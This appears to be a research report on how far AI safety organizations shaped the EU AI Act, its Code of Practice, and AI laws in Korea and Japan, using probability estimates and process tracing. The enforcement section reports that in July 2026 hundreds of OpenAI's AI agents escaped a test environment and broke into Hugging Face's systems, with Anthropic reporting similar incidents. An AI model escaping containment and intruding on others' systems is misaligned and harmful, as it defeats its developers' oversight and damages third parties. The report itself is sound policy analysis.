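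This report earlier estimated that, as of July 2021, there was a 10% chance of special testing duties for the most capable models. ChatGPT, the Parliament's position and the American order might have raised that chance to 55% without any work by safety organizations in Brussels. With their work, including their part in the resistance to France, Germany and Italy, 65% seems reasonable. On these estimates, most of the increase since 2021 would have come from events the organizations did not control.

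The drafts that Spain and the Commission exchanged in October and November 2023 should show when a tier for the most capable models first appeared. The drafts' cover notes, or testimony from the Spanish negotiators, might show who suggested it. If the first of these drafts contained a version of The Future Society's categories, that would be strong evidence of the organization's influence. A request from the French government to spare Mistral would instead suggest that the upper tier survived because it was narrow.

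### Why the upper tier covers severe risks

The strongest case for the safety organizations' influence is in the risks that the upper tier covers. The Parliament's June 2023 list did not mention weapons or loss of control over AI. In July, Brakel and Uuk warned that general-purpose systems could help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. They asked for audits to look for dangerous capabilities and "systemic risks to society as a whole". A recital on systemic risk in the final Act mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and problems of controlling models and aligning them with human intent. Digital-rights groups had mostly pressed for other things, so their lobbying is less likely to explain the inclusion of these risks than to explain the coverage of GPAI as a whole.

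But the same recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches". In the weeks before the deal, the American order had addressed AI-enabled weapons, the G7 countries had published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The negotiators could have taken the list from these documents rather than from FLI. All three documents would still exist in a baseline where the safety organizations stay silent only in Brussels. If the organizations helped shape them in London or Washington, their total influence on the Act would be larger than their direct influence on EU lawmakers.

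The term "systemic risk" is not distinctive either, since Brakel and Uuk themselves cited the Digital Services Act when they asked for rules on harms to society. The upper tier also addresses more than catastrophes, because the recital covers discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy, which digital-rights groups had raised for years.

Another explanation is that the companies themselves made severe risks prominent. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that large AI companies defend themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned publicly about advanced AI in 2023, and such warnings may have made officials take the subject more seriously. But in the documents they sent to member states, Google, Microsoft and Meta mostly asked for fewer or lighter duties.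 So the industry may have helped make severe risks a respectable concern, but it is less likely to have been the source of binding rules about them.

If the Act had an upper tier, I would put the chance that it explicitly covered risks such as weapons and loss of control at about 60% without the safety organizations and 75% with them. Combining these figures with the chances of having an upper tier at all gives:

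without the safety organizations: 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%

with them: 0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 49%

The difference is about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for covering GPAI at all. The difference would be larger if the international documents mattered less than the recital suggests. If officials had copied the list directly from the Bletchley declaration, the 60% would be too low and most of the difference would disappear.

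Comparing successive drafts of the recital from December 2023 and January 2024 could settle much of this. Wording that matched the G7 code or the Bletchley declaration would suggest that those documents were the source, while a phrase that had appeared only in a safety organization's submission would suggest that it came from that organization. The officials who wrote the recital could also say which papers they used.

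## Who decided what the Code of Practice says about severe risks?

Thirteen experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code of Practice, and two of the nine who worked on severe risks came from AI safety organizations. But these organizations probably changed only a small part of it, because the Act already required much of what the Code covers and the leading companies had already promised much of the rest.

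Drafting of the code began after the Act had passed, so the baseline here takes the Act as given. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models, in addition to the duties already described, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting. Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage a code with the details, due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code appeared, the Commission could issue common rules. Companies would therefore almost certainly have received some kind of detailed instructions even without input from safety organizations.

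The idea of a code doesn't seem to have come from the safety organizations either. It apparently came from France, Germany and Italy, which suggested in November 2023 that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of untested legal rules. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed a code before the trilogues. In the final Act, the code became a way to comply with binding rules. Companies can refuse to sign it, but they must then show the Commission that they comply by other means.

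The Act's articles don't list the systemic risks, require anyone outside the company to test a model, or specify when a risk is too high for release. Whoever filled these gaps could have a large effect on what the rules said. They were unlikely to affect when the rules applied, because the duties began on 2 August 2025 whether or not the Code was ready.

### The people who wrote it

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024, and nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. They joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The European Commission assigned the other three to systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance, respectively.

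The chairs and vice-chairs of the groups wrote the text. The AI Office appointed them, according to the European Commission, and they worked unpaid. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments from the participants after each one. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

The chairs who drafted the Code had unusual freedom. They could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, and sometimes did, whereas the bodies that write European technical standards look for consensus. But the Code would have been of little use if the companies had refused to sign it, and it needed a positive assessment from the AI Office and a board of member states. Both gave one within about three weeks of publication, which suggests that the chairs had already dealt with the main objections.

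The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers severe risks. Two of the chapter's nine authors clearly came from AI safety organizations. Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, which had commented on the White Paper in 2020, and Daniel Privitera ran the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl had worked on the British government's AI safety institute. The other five, including Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, worked at universities.

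Yoshua Bengio is the hardest to classify. He was a professor in Montréal and one of the most prominent AI researchers, but he had also signed FLI's 2023 letter and led an international report on AI safety for governments. In June 2025, a month before the Code came out, he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI. By this report's definition, he was an individual academic when the AI Office appointed him, but a reader could reasonably count him as part of the safety movement.

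Three influential members of the Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the working groups' leaders, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

### Was that outside influence?

One answer is that the Commission decided. No safety organization could appoint a chair. In a joint statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the chapter's authors described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. If officials choose an expert because they want strict rules, the officials are responsible for the strictness, not the expert's employer.

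The other answer is that a person who writes a rule has more influence over it than anyone who sends in comments. Anderljung had argued for outside scrutiny of the most capable models before he became a vice-chair. It would be odd to count a letter from GovAI to the AI Office as influence but not a GovAI staff member drafting the Code.

The baseline resolves part of this disagreement, because it asks who would have held the pen instead. In 2024, relatively few people knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Many of them worked for AI companies, which had an obvious conflict of interest, and most of the rest worked for government institutes, universities or safety organizations. The AI Office's next choices would therefore probably have shared many of Anderljung's and Privitera's views. One can write the chance of a clause without the two of them as:

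chance without them = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here *s* is the chance that replacements for the drafters from safety organizations would have wanted the clause as much as they did, *a* is the chance that the clause gets in if the drafters want it, and *b* is the chance that it gets in if replacements don't care about it. If *s* is close to 1, appointing people from safety organizations made little difference, however much they wrote.

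This calculation leaves out the years that safety organizations and their donors had spent training people and paying for research on severe risks, which helped create the pool from which the AI Office chose. Removing that work would change much more history than the baseline allows.

The drafters signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing, so it will be hard to learn more from them. For now, the evidence is mostly the successive drafts, leaked lobbying papers and participants' accounts of their own roles. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, says it "contributed significantly" and took part in all four groups. Hundreds of organizations were involved, and many could make the same claim without being able to identify a sentence they changed.

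### The list of risks

The companies and the digital-rights groups fought over which risks a signatory would have to examine. The severe risks stayed on the list throughout:

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
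| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Only if the company finds that it is a systemic risk |

According to the law firm DLA Piper, the first draft also listed the use of models to automate AI research. The second draft divided the risks into two levels. Companies would have to identify and reduce risks on the upper level but only consider those on the lower one.

Google and Microsoft then asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the lower level. They used identical wording in confidential papers obtained for *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl. The drafters made the change in the third draft. Because the request was specific and came shortly before the change, it is fairly strong evidence of company influence. It is not conclusive, since the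 drafters might have decided for themselves that other parts of the Act handled discrimination better.

Digital-rights groups protested, and so did lawmakers who had negotiated the Act. Fortune reported in March 2025 that the lawmakers had written to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, saying that companies had to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy as systemic risks. They argued that a voluntary code could not narrow a law that the Parliament and Council had agreed. Schaake replied that the drafters looked forward to further talks.

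The protest had some effect. The final version dropped the two levels, a change that Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcomed in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre. Companies must now analyze whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic. But the final text names four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess, and discrimination isn't one of them. Torchio and Goodger wanted a later revision to add it.

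Safety organizations probably did little to put the severe risks on the Code's list. The Act's recital on systemic risk already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so almost any drafter would have started with them. If the organizations helped get that recital into the Act, they deserve credit for that, but also crediting them for the Code's list would count the same effect twice.

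### Outside evaluation

The clause on outside evaluation is the part of the Code most likely to reflect the influence of AI safety organizations. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for compulsory checks by an outside body before release, but the Act allows companies to test their own models. The Code goes further than the Act by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk. A company can skip this step if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one that already passed, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts (FLI, 2025). The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

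A representative of a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had pushed back on external evaluation, though much less than on copyright. The drafters kept it despite this opposition, and although the Act's articles did not require it. That makes it a better test of their influence than the list of risks.

The clause had other supporters, however. The G7's code of conduct already recommended outside testing, and some companies let outside groups examine their models before release. With the actual drafters, the clause might have had a 70% chance of surviving. With two indifferent people in place of Anderljung and Privitera, 50% seems reasonable, since the other seven would still have been there. If the chance that their replacements would have shared their views was two in three, the formula gives:

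2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.50 ≈ 63%

By these guesses, the two appointments added about 7 percentage points. If Bengio also counts as part of a safety organization, the 50% might fall to 40%, and the difference would grow to 10 points. Comments from FLI and similar groups might have added a few more points.

The drafters probably did not get everything they wanted. Earlier drafts protected employees who report dangers, but the final chapter only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive. Soder and Prović (2025) note in *From Code to Compliance* that this directive probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. In 2024, Bengio had publicly endorsed a call by current and former AI company employees for such protection. Its removal from a text with his name on it suggests that the companies or the Commission could overrule the drafters.

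### Safety frameworks and what companies had already promised

The chapter's first commitment is to write a safety and security framework, which sets out how the company will find, measure and limit severe risks. The company must define in advance how much risk is too much, test the model at set points, and then decide whether to proceed, add safeguards or stop.

Soder and Prović point out that this closely resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had also promised to publish such frameworks. In Soder and Prović's view, the Code mostly gives legal weight to principles that governments and companies had already agreed on. It adds precision and enforcement by specifying what companies must document and when, and by requiring them to send the AI Office a report on each model.

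On this view, the baseline already contained most of the framework commitment. Drafters with no ties to safety organizations would probably have copied the companies' policies too, since those were the only working examples. The organizations' influence came earlier, through the policies themselves. When Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, it credited help from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Like any work behind the Bletchley declaration, that help counts toward the organizations' total influence but not their direct effect on the Code. By late 2025, METR was borrowing from the Code. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) drew primarily on the Code and only secondarily on common features of company policies.

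Corporate Europe Observatory found that the AI Office invited the companies developing large models to separate workshops with the chairs. Nearly half of the invited companies, 15 in all, were American. Everyone else mainly attended crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions beforehand and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

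The Commission's defense in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) was that the Code was addressed mainly to model providers. The Act also gives them a stronger role, since the AI Office may invite them to take part in drafting, while other groups may only "support the process". Google, however, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

Corporate Europe Observatory relied partly on anonymous sources, but the leaked papers and the list of invited companies support its main finding. The Code could also reflect both companies' privileged access and what they were already doing. Companies used their access where the Code would have required something new of them, above all on copyright and discrimination. They had less reason to resist a severe-risk framework they had already written. Existing practice therefore better explains the severe-risk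 commitments, while privileged access better explains the changes that digital-rights groups opposed.

Neither the AI safety organizations nor the digital-rights groups attended the company workshops, but two safety organizations, GovAI and the KIRA Center, had staff among the drafters. If the digital-rights groups had also had two vice-chairs, discrimination might have stayed on the compulsory list.

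Several parties pushed for a simpler Code. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Virkkunen promised in February 2025 that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission, and the final chapter has ten. Some of the reduction came from merging and tidying, so the number of commitments is a poor measure of how much the companies gained.

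### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is further evidence that companies objected more to other parts of the Code than to the part on severe risks.

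Most signatories don't make models with systemic risk, so the chapter's drafters expected it to cover only five to 15 providers at a time, according to Soder and Prović.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

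It first used its powers later that month, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

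The requests came soon after a serious incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

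The Act may not cover these incidents, because the models were still being tested. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers disagree. The Code doesn't fully cover testing either. Torchio and Goodger warned in September 2025 that companies need to give regulators a full report only when they release a model, and asked for interim reports before then. FLI staff contributed to their brief, so safety organizations may well try to add interim reports to the next version of the Code.

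On 6 November 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She described requests for information as the usual first step and said that investigations could follow, though several news outlets called these requests an investigation.

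The drafters still have influence at this stage. Punto Informatico reports that Bengio sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal analysis of how companies should read one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Experts who did not help draft the Code can still affect what it means in practice through analyses like this one.

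Virkkunen also told the reporters that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires testing but not by outsiders. That requirement, with its two exceptions, comes from the Code. If the AI Office also holds Meta and other non-signatories to the clause, even a 7-point effect on its chance of adoption would matter more. But the AI Office plans to review the Code by 2027. If the clause lasted only two years, those 7 points would add 0.07 × 2 = 0.14 years of outside evaluation on average, compared with 1.4 years if it lasted for 20.

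## Can the three governments be treated as independent cases?

The three governments are only partly independent cases. Korean officials compared their rules with the EU's and followed the United States on one important number. Korea and Japan also founded AI safety institutes (AISIs) after international summits. These are government-backed bodies that test and study advanced models. A safety organization that influenced the EU's rules, the US number or the summits may therefore have affected Korean or Japanese policy without contacting either government.

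### How EU rules spread

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either de facto, when companies apply the rules worldwide, or de jure, when other governments adopt similar law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) built on work by the law professor Anu Bradford to predict whether the AI Act would have either effect. It argued that if EU rules were likely to spread, designing them well would matter to the whole world. Anderljung, who later helped draft the Code of Practice, was then head of policy at GovAI, so at least one safety organization had a reason to work in Brussels that went beyond Europe.

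The de facto effect depends on how much it costs to sell two versions of a product. A company that wants to stay in the EU market must build a compliant version and then decide whether to keep a non-compliant one for everyone else. A rule about training data may mean training two models, so the company is likely to sell the compliant one everywhere. A rule that chatbots must disclose that they are AI changes only the interface, so keeping two versions is cheap. Companies sometimes keep two versions even under the EU's privacy law. When WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021, some of the most criticized changes applied only outside Europe.

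The effect of one government's AI law depends partly on the rules companies already follow elsewhere. If a company already lets outside experts test its models because of the EU's Code, a Korean law requiring the same tests would add little for Korean users of those models.

For the de jure effect, Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels:

| Channel | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
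| Voluntary copying | A government thinks the EU's rules suit its own goals | A Brazilian legislator called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for an AI bill |
| Multilateral agreement | EU ideas enter international principles or standards, which other governments then adopt | The OECD's AI principles share many concepts with the EU's ethics guidelines |
| Pressure from firms | Firms that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs | Firms helped to spread an EU standard for environmental management |
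| Conditions set by the EU | The EU offers easier access to countries with equivalent rules | Japan strengthened its privacy rules and gained easier data transfers from the EU |

They expected voluntary copying to matter most for AI. The environmental standard was the only clear case they found in which pressure from firms spread an EU rule. They also doubted that the EU would set conditions, because they did not expect its AI rules to reward countries with equivalent laws.

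Siegmann and Anderljung warn that a similar foreign law does not prove that the EU caused it. AI is new everywhere, so two governments may independently choose the same solution to the same problem. They suggest checking which rule came first and tracing the specific path by which one could have influenced the other. In process tracing, the first check is roughly a hoop test, while a traced path can come close to a smoking gun. Enactment dates can mislead, because foreign officials can read a draft years before it becomes law.

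The EU and Korea both require labels on AI-generated content, but Korea might well have required them even if the EU had never considered them. California had passed a law in 2018 that made some bots identify themselves, and deepfake pornography gave Korea an urgent reason of its own. The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* cites research by a security company which found that 53% of the people shown in deepfake pornography were Korean.

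### Korea's act beside the EU's

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) sets out the two laws article by article. These are the main differences:

| | EU AI Act | Korea's framework act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Eight practices, with more from December 2026 | None |
| Assessment by an outside body | Required for some products and biometric systems | Not required |
| Uses with extra duties | Eight areas, plus products under safety law | Ten areas, which the government can extend by decree |
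| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about €21,500) |

The EU and Korean lists of sensitive uses overlap a good deal. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Korean act, includes hiring, loans, student assessment, energy, drinking water and transport, all of which the EU also covers. The Korean list also includes nuclear safety, which the EU list does not. It does not name border control, courts or elections, as the EU list does, although its item on decisions by public bodies might cover some of them. The overlap is weak evidence of copying, since Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted in 2022 that AI in hiring and lending would be controversial everywhere.

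The duties attached to these uses are better evidence. Both laws require a provider to manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep documentation and explain something about how the system works. The Korean act's list has no equivalent of the EU's requirements on data quality, accuracy and robustness. Korea could have taken the shared duties from the AI Act. But the EU's expert group had recommended most of them in 2019, and similar ideas entered the OECD's principles that May, so Korea, an OECD member, could have found them there instead.

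The definition of an AI system has the same problem. Korea's covers systems that infer predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying levels of autonomy and adaptability. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* notes that this resembles both the EU's and the OECD's definitions. The OECD revised its definition in 2023 and the final AI Act followed it closely, so the resemblance does not show that Korea copied the EU.

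A Korean legislator introduced the country's first AI bill in July 2020, nine months before the Commission's proposal, so Korea did not get the idea of an AI law from that proposal, though the Commission's White Paper was already public. Korea's final act came four months after the EU's AI Act entered into force, so its details could have come from the EU.

There are also documented links between the EU and Korea. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that Korea based its AI act's concepts and duties on international discussions, including the EU's AI Act. When the ministry drafted the enforcement decree in 2025, it noted that the EU also exempts national security. Korea's AISI translated and annotated the EU's Code of Practice in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, a guide by 최, 송 and colleagues that does not state official policy. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without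 borders* says that the EU and Korea work together on AI safety and standards through a digital partnership.

Most of this evidence dates from after the Assembly passed the act. It shows that officials read EU texts when they worked out the details, but it is less useful for judging what inspired the statute. The parliamentary committee's review reports on the 19 bills would help more, because they should show which foreign provisions its staff compared. If a Korean bill from before April 2021 already had the main duties, the EU AI Act would be a much less likely source.

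### Is the likeness superficial?

In *Korea's New AI Law*, Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano argue that Korea did not follow the EU and that the similarities between their laws are "merely superficial". They wrote for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, and are openly critical of the EU's AI Act. Their best evidence is that Korea's law bans no uses of AI, requires no outside assessment and sets very low fines.

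The EU's maximum fines are far larger than Korea's, though the gap is smaller than the top figures suggest. The EU's 7% maximum applies only to banned practices, which have no Korean equivalent. For breaking the duties on high-risk systems, the EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and €15 million is about 700 times the Korean maximum. Korea fines companies for only three failures: not telling users about AI, not appointing a required local representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A company that neglects its risk management plan can't be fined for it until it disobeys an order to fix the problem.

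Lee-Makiyama and colleagues also say that developers have no specific duties for transparency or record-keeping, but the statute imposes both. Article 31 requires companies to notify users and label AI-generated content. Article 34 requires providers of high-impact AI to keep documents on their safety measures, for five years under the draft decree. Lee-Makiyama and colleagues themselves describe the duty to disclose under Article 31, which contradicts their claim.

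They also say that Korea does not single out general-purpose AI. The act does not use the term, but Article 32 puts separate safety duties on systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, much as the EU does for models with systemic risk. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the same system can fall under both these duties and the duties for high-impact uses. The EU has a similar overlap when a company builds a very capable model into a high-risk product.

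They overstate two of the differences. They call the EU's assessment before sale a licensing regime in practice, but providers can do the assessment themselves for most high-risk systems that product-safety law does not cover. They also contrast Korea with the EU's AI Liability Directive, which never became law. They overstate one similarity too, saying that high-impact systems in Korea must undergo a review submitted to the ministry. Korea's draft decree instead sets out how a company can ask the ministry to confirm that a system is high-impact.

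The two laws place fairly similar requirements on companies but set very different penalties for breaking them. Korea could have copied parts of the AI Act despite its low fines, because a government can borrow another's categories and still choose weak enforcement. The fines are evidence of how much the drafters wanted to constrain companies, but the evidence of where they got their ideas is in the categories. If a safety organization got a clause into the AI Act and Korea copied it with a fine that a large company would barely notice, the organization influenced Korean law but may have changed little in practice.

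### What Japan's law owes to the EU

Japan's AI Promotion Act has little in common with the EU's AI Act. It has no risk levels, bans, penalties or special duties for high-risk uses, and it applies mainly within Japan. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the Act's only sanction as a "name and shame" mechanism.

The EU could still have influenced Japan as a model to avoid. The Diet passed the law nine months after the AI Act entered into force, and by then companies had complained loudly about the EU's rules. Japanese officials may have chosen a lighter law partly in reaction, but they might have written the same law if they had ignored the EU. Japan's government adopted non-binding principles for AI in March 2019, which Japan AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists among the country's main AI policies. That was four months before von der Leyen promised an AI law, so Japan's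 preference for soft law is older than the European example.

The idea that Japan was avoiding the EU's example is plausible but unproven without evidence such as minutes in which the officials drafting the law named particular EU duties as mistakes. An early draft whose binding duties were dropped from later versions as criticism of the AI Act grew would be even stronger evidence.

Japan moved its privacy rules closer to the EU's when it stood to gain easier data transfers. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, so different legal traditions are not the only explanation for the gap between European and Japanese AI law.

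European ideas may also reach Japan through international bodies. Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to write guidelines consistent with international standards. Siegmann and Anderljung found that the EU generally has considerable influence at the International Organization for Standardization, though they expected American and Chinese competition to weaken that influence on AI standards. Japan works through the OECD and led the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI.

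### The summits and the safety institutes

Governments copied one another more clearly when they founded AI safety institutes. *Global AI Safety Institutes* (유, 노 and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates. Britain announced the first institute in November 2023, when it hosted the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own there. Japan opened one on 14 February 2024. Canada announced plans for an institute in April, and Korea did so in May at the follow-up summit in Seoul, which it hosted jointly with Britain. Five governments deciding independently would have been very unlikely to choose the same kind of body within seven months.

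The influence between governments can also be traced. 유 and colleagues, who work at a Korean software policy institute, link Japan's decision to the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process. They surveyed the British, American and Japanese institutes to work out what Korea's should do. Seven months after the Seoul summit, the Assembly passed the framework act, whose Article 12 gives the Korean institute a legal basis.

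In its first projects, Japan's institute drew more visibly on American work than on the EU's AI Act. It published a Japanese translation of a voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and then compared the framework with Japan's own guidelines for business.

Safety organizations had some part in the summits, but it is hard to say how much difference they made. The British government invited several of them to Bletchley, including FLI and GovAI, so they had access. Their contribution to Seoul is easier to identify, because the 16 companies that promised there to publish safety frameworks were following a practice that Anthropic had begun with help from METR.

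유 and colleagues instead attribute governments' worry to the spread of generative AI and to warnings from the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and former Google head Eric Schmidt. Their table of risks, which includes help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI, comes from the interim version of the international report that Bengio led. If Bengio counts as an individual academic and not as part of the safety movement, his influence on Korean thinking belongs in the baseline.

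There seems to be no public evidence that a safety organization asked the Japanese or Korean government to set up an institute. Any influence probably came through Britain. Even without the safety organizations, the British government wanted the country to become a global hub for AI safety, and ChatGPT would have made a summit attractive. But that summit might have paid less attention to severe risks. If Britain had not gone on to found an institute, Japan and Korea would probably not have set up bodies with the same name and purpose so soon.

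### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in a law on frontier AI that September, and it appeared in Korea's draft decree two months later.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the ministry considered foreign rules, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". It cites California's 10^26 and the EU's 10^25 but does not name Biden's order. Korean officials therefore knew both figures and chose the one that covers fewer models. In January 2026 the government believed no existing model met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first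 in world*.

Safety organizations probably had some part in making 10^26 the American figure. In July 2023, three months before the order, Anderljung led a paper on regulating the most capable models that gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. But staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also co-wrote the paper. The figure was also a fairly obvious choice, since it was the first power of ten above most estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. White House officials could have arrived at it without reading the paper. Early drafts of the order, or testimony from the people who wrote it, might show how they chose it.

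The evidence is better for California. In 2024, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, co-sponsored a bill there that used the same figure. The governor vetoed it, but a less strict successor from the same state senator became law in 2025.

If these efforts made 10^26 look like the American standard, they may have weakened Korea's rule. The ministry said it wanted the minimum necessary regulation, and it could cite the American figure to justify a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. So one can't assume that influence abroad always makes rules stricter, though Korea might have chosen an even higher threshold without an American precedent.

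### What this does to the estimates

Each baseline removes only the safety organizations' direct influence on the government making the law, so the baseline for Korea still includes any influence that reached Korea through Brussels, London or Washington.

Suppose that a group's work in Brussels raises the chance of a clause entering the AI Act by 15 percentage points. Korea adopts a similar clause with a probability of 40% if the EU has it and 10% if the EU does not. All these numbers are invented. The group's indirect effect in Korea is:

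effect on the EU clause × (chance in Korea if the EU has it − chance if the EU does not)

0.15 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 4.5 percentage points

If the group also lobbies in Seoul and adds 2 points there, its total effect on the Korean clause is 6.5 points. With a baseline that removes only its work in Seoul, the estimated effect would be 2 points, less than a third of the total.

The result depends on how much the EU's decision really changes Korea's, which is the reason for Siegmann and Anderljung's warning:

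| How Korea responds to the EU | Chance if the EU has the clause | Chance if it does not | Indirect effect of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea mostly copies the EU | 40% | 10% | +4.5 points |
| Both answer the same problem | 40% | 35% | +0.75 points |
| Korea treats the EU as a model to avoid | 5% | 10% | −0.75 points |

In both of the first two rows, the EU has the clause and Korea has a 40% chance of adopting it, so an observer would see no difference between them. The rows differ only in Korea's chance of adopting the clause without the EU's example, which nobody can observe directly. The order in time and the traced paths help to estimate that chance.

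Indirect effects can add up across countries. If ten countries responded as Korea does in the first row, the group's work in Brussels would lead to an average of 0.45 additional clauses abroad, compared with 0.15 in the EU. If weak enforcement made each copy worth a tenth as much as the original, the clauses abroad would together be worth the equivalent of 0.045 EU clauses, less than a third of the effect in the EU.

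Which total to use depends on the question. A donor who wants to know what a group achieved should include its indirect effects. Someone who wants to know why the Korean Assembly acted should treat the EU's AI Act as part of the momentum toward regulation in Korea, regardless of who shaped the Act. Both approaches are reasonable as long as the same effect isn't counted twice, once in a worldwide estimate for the EU and again in a separate estimate for Korea.

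Copying also weakens comparisons between the three governments. Anthropologists have known this since the 1880s as Galton's problem: if two societies share a custom because one borrowed it from the other, they don't provide two independent pieces of evidence about what causes the custom. For an average over *n* equally related cases, statisticians use this approximation:

effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

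Here *r* is the correlation between the cases, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are copies. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the three governments count as 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 effective cases. Three governments are too few to measure *r*, so the formula only shows how quickly the number of effective cases falls as *r* rises.

The same problem makes Japan a poor example of a government that safety organizations didn't influence. Even if they rarely lobbied in Tokyo, Japan's AI safety institute could still have depended on them, because they might have helped to bring about the British institute and Japan might have copied it.

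The correlation also differs between provisions. Korean officials could see the EU's choices on bans and fines and made very different ones, so Korea is nearly a separate case there. The Japanese and Korean institutes are closer to copies of the British one, so on their own they are weak evidence of what either government would have founded.

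## Would Japan have kept to soft law anyway?

Japan would very probably have passed an AI law without penalties in 2025 even if AI safety organizations had never approached its government. But its preference for soft law was weaker than that law suggests. In February 2024, experts working with the ruling party drafted binding duties for developers of the most powerful models, and in November 2026 the government proposed something similar. No known evidence suggests that a safety organization in Japan caused either proposal.

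### Eight years of guidelines

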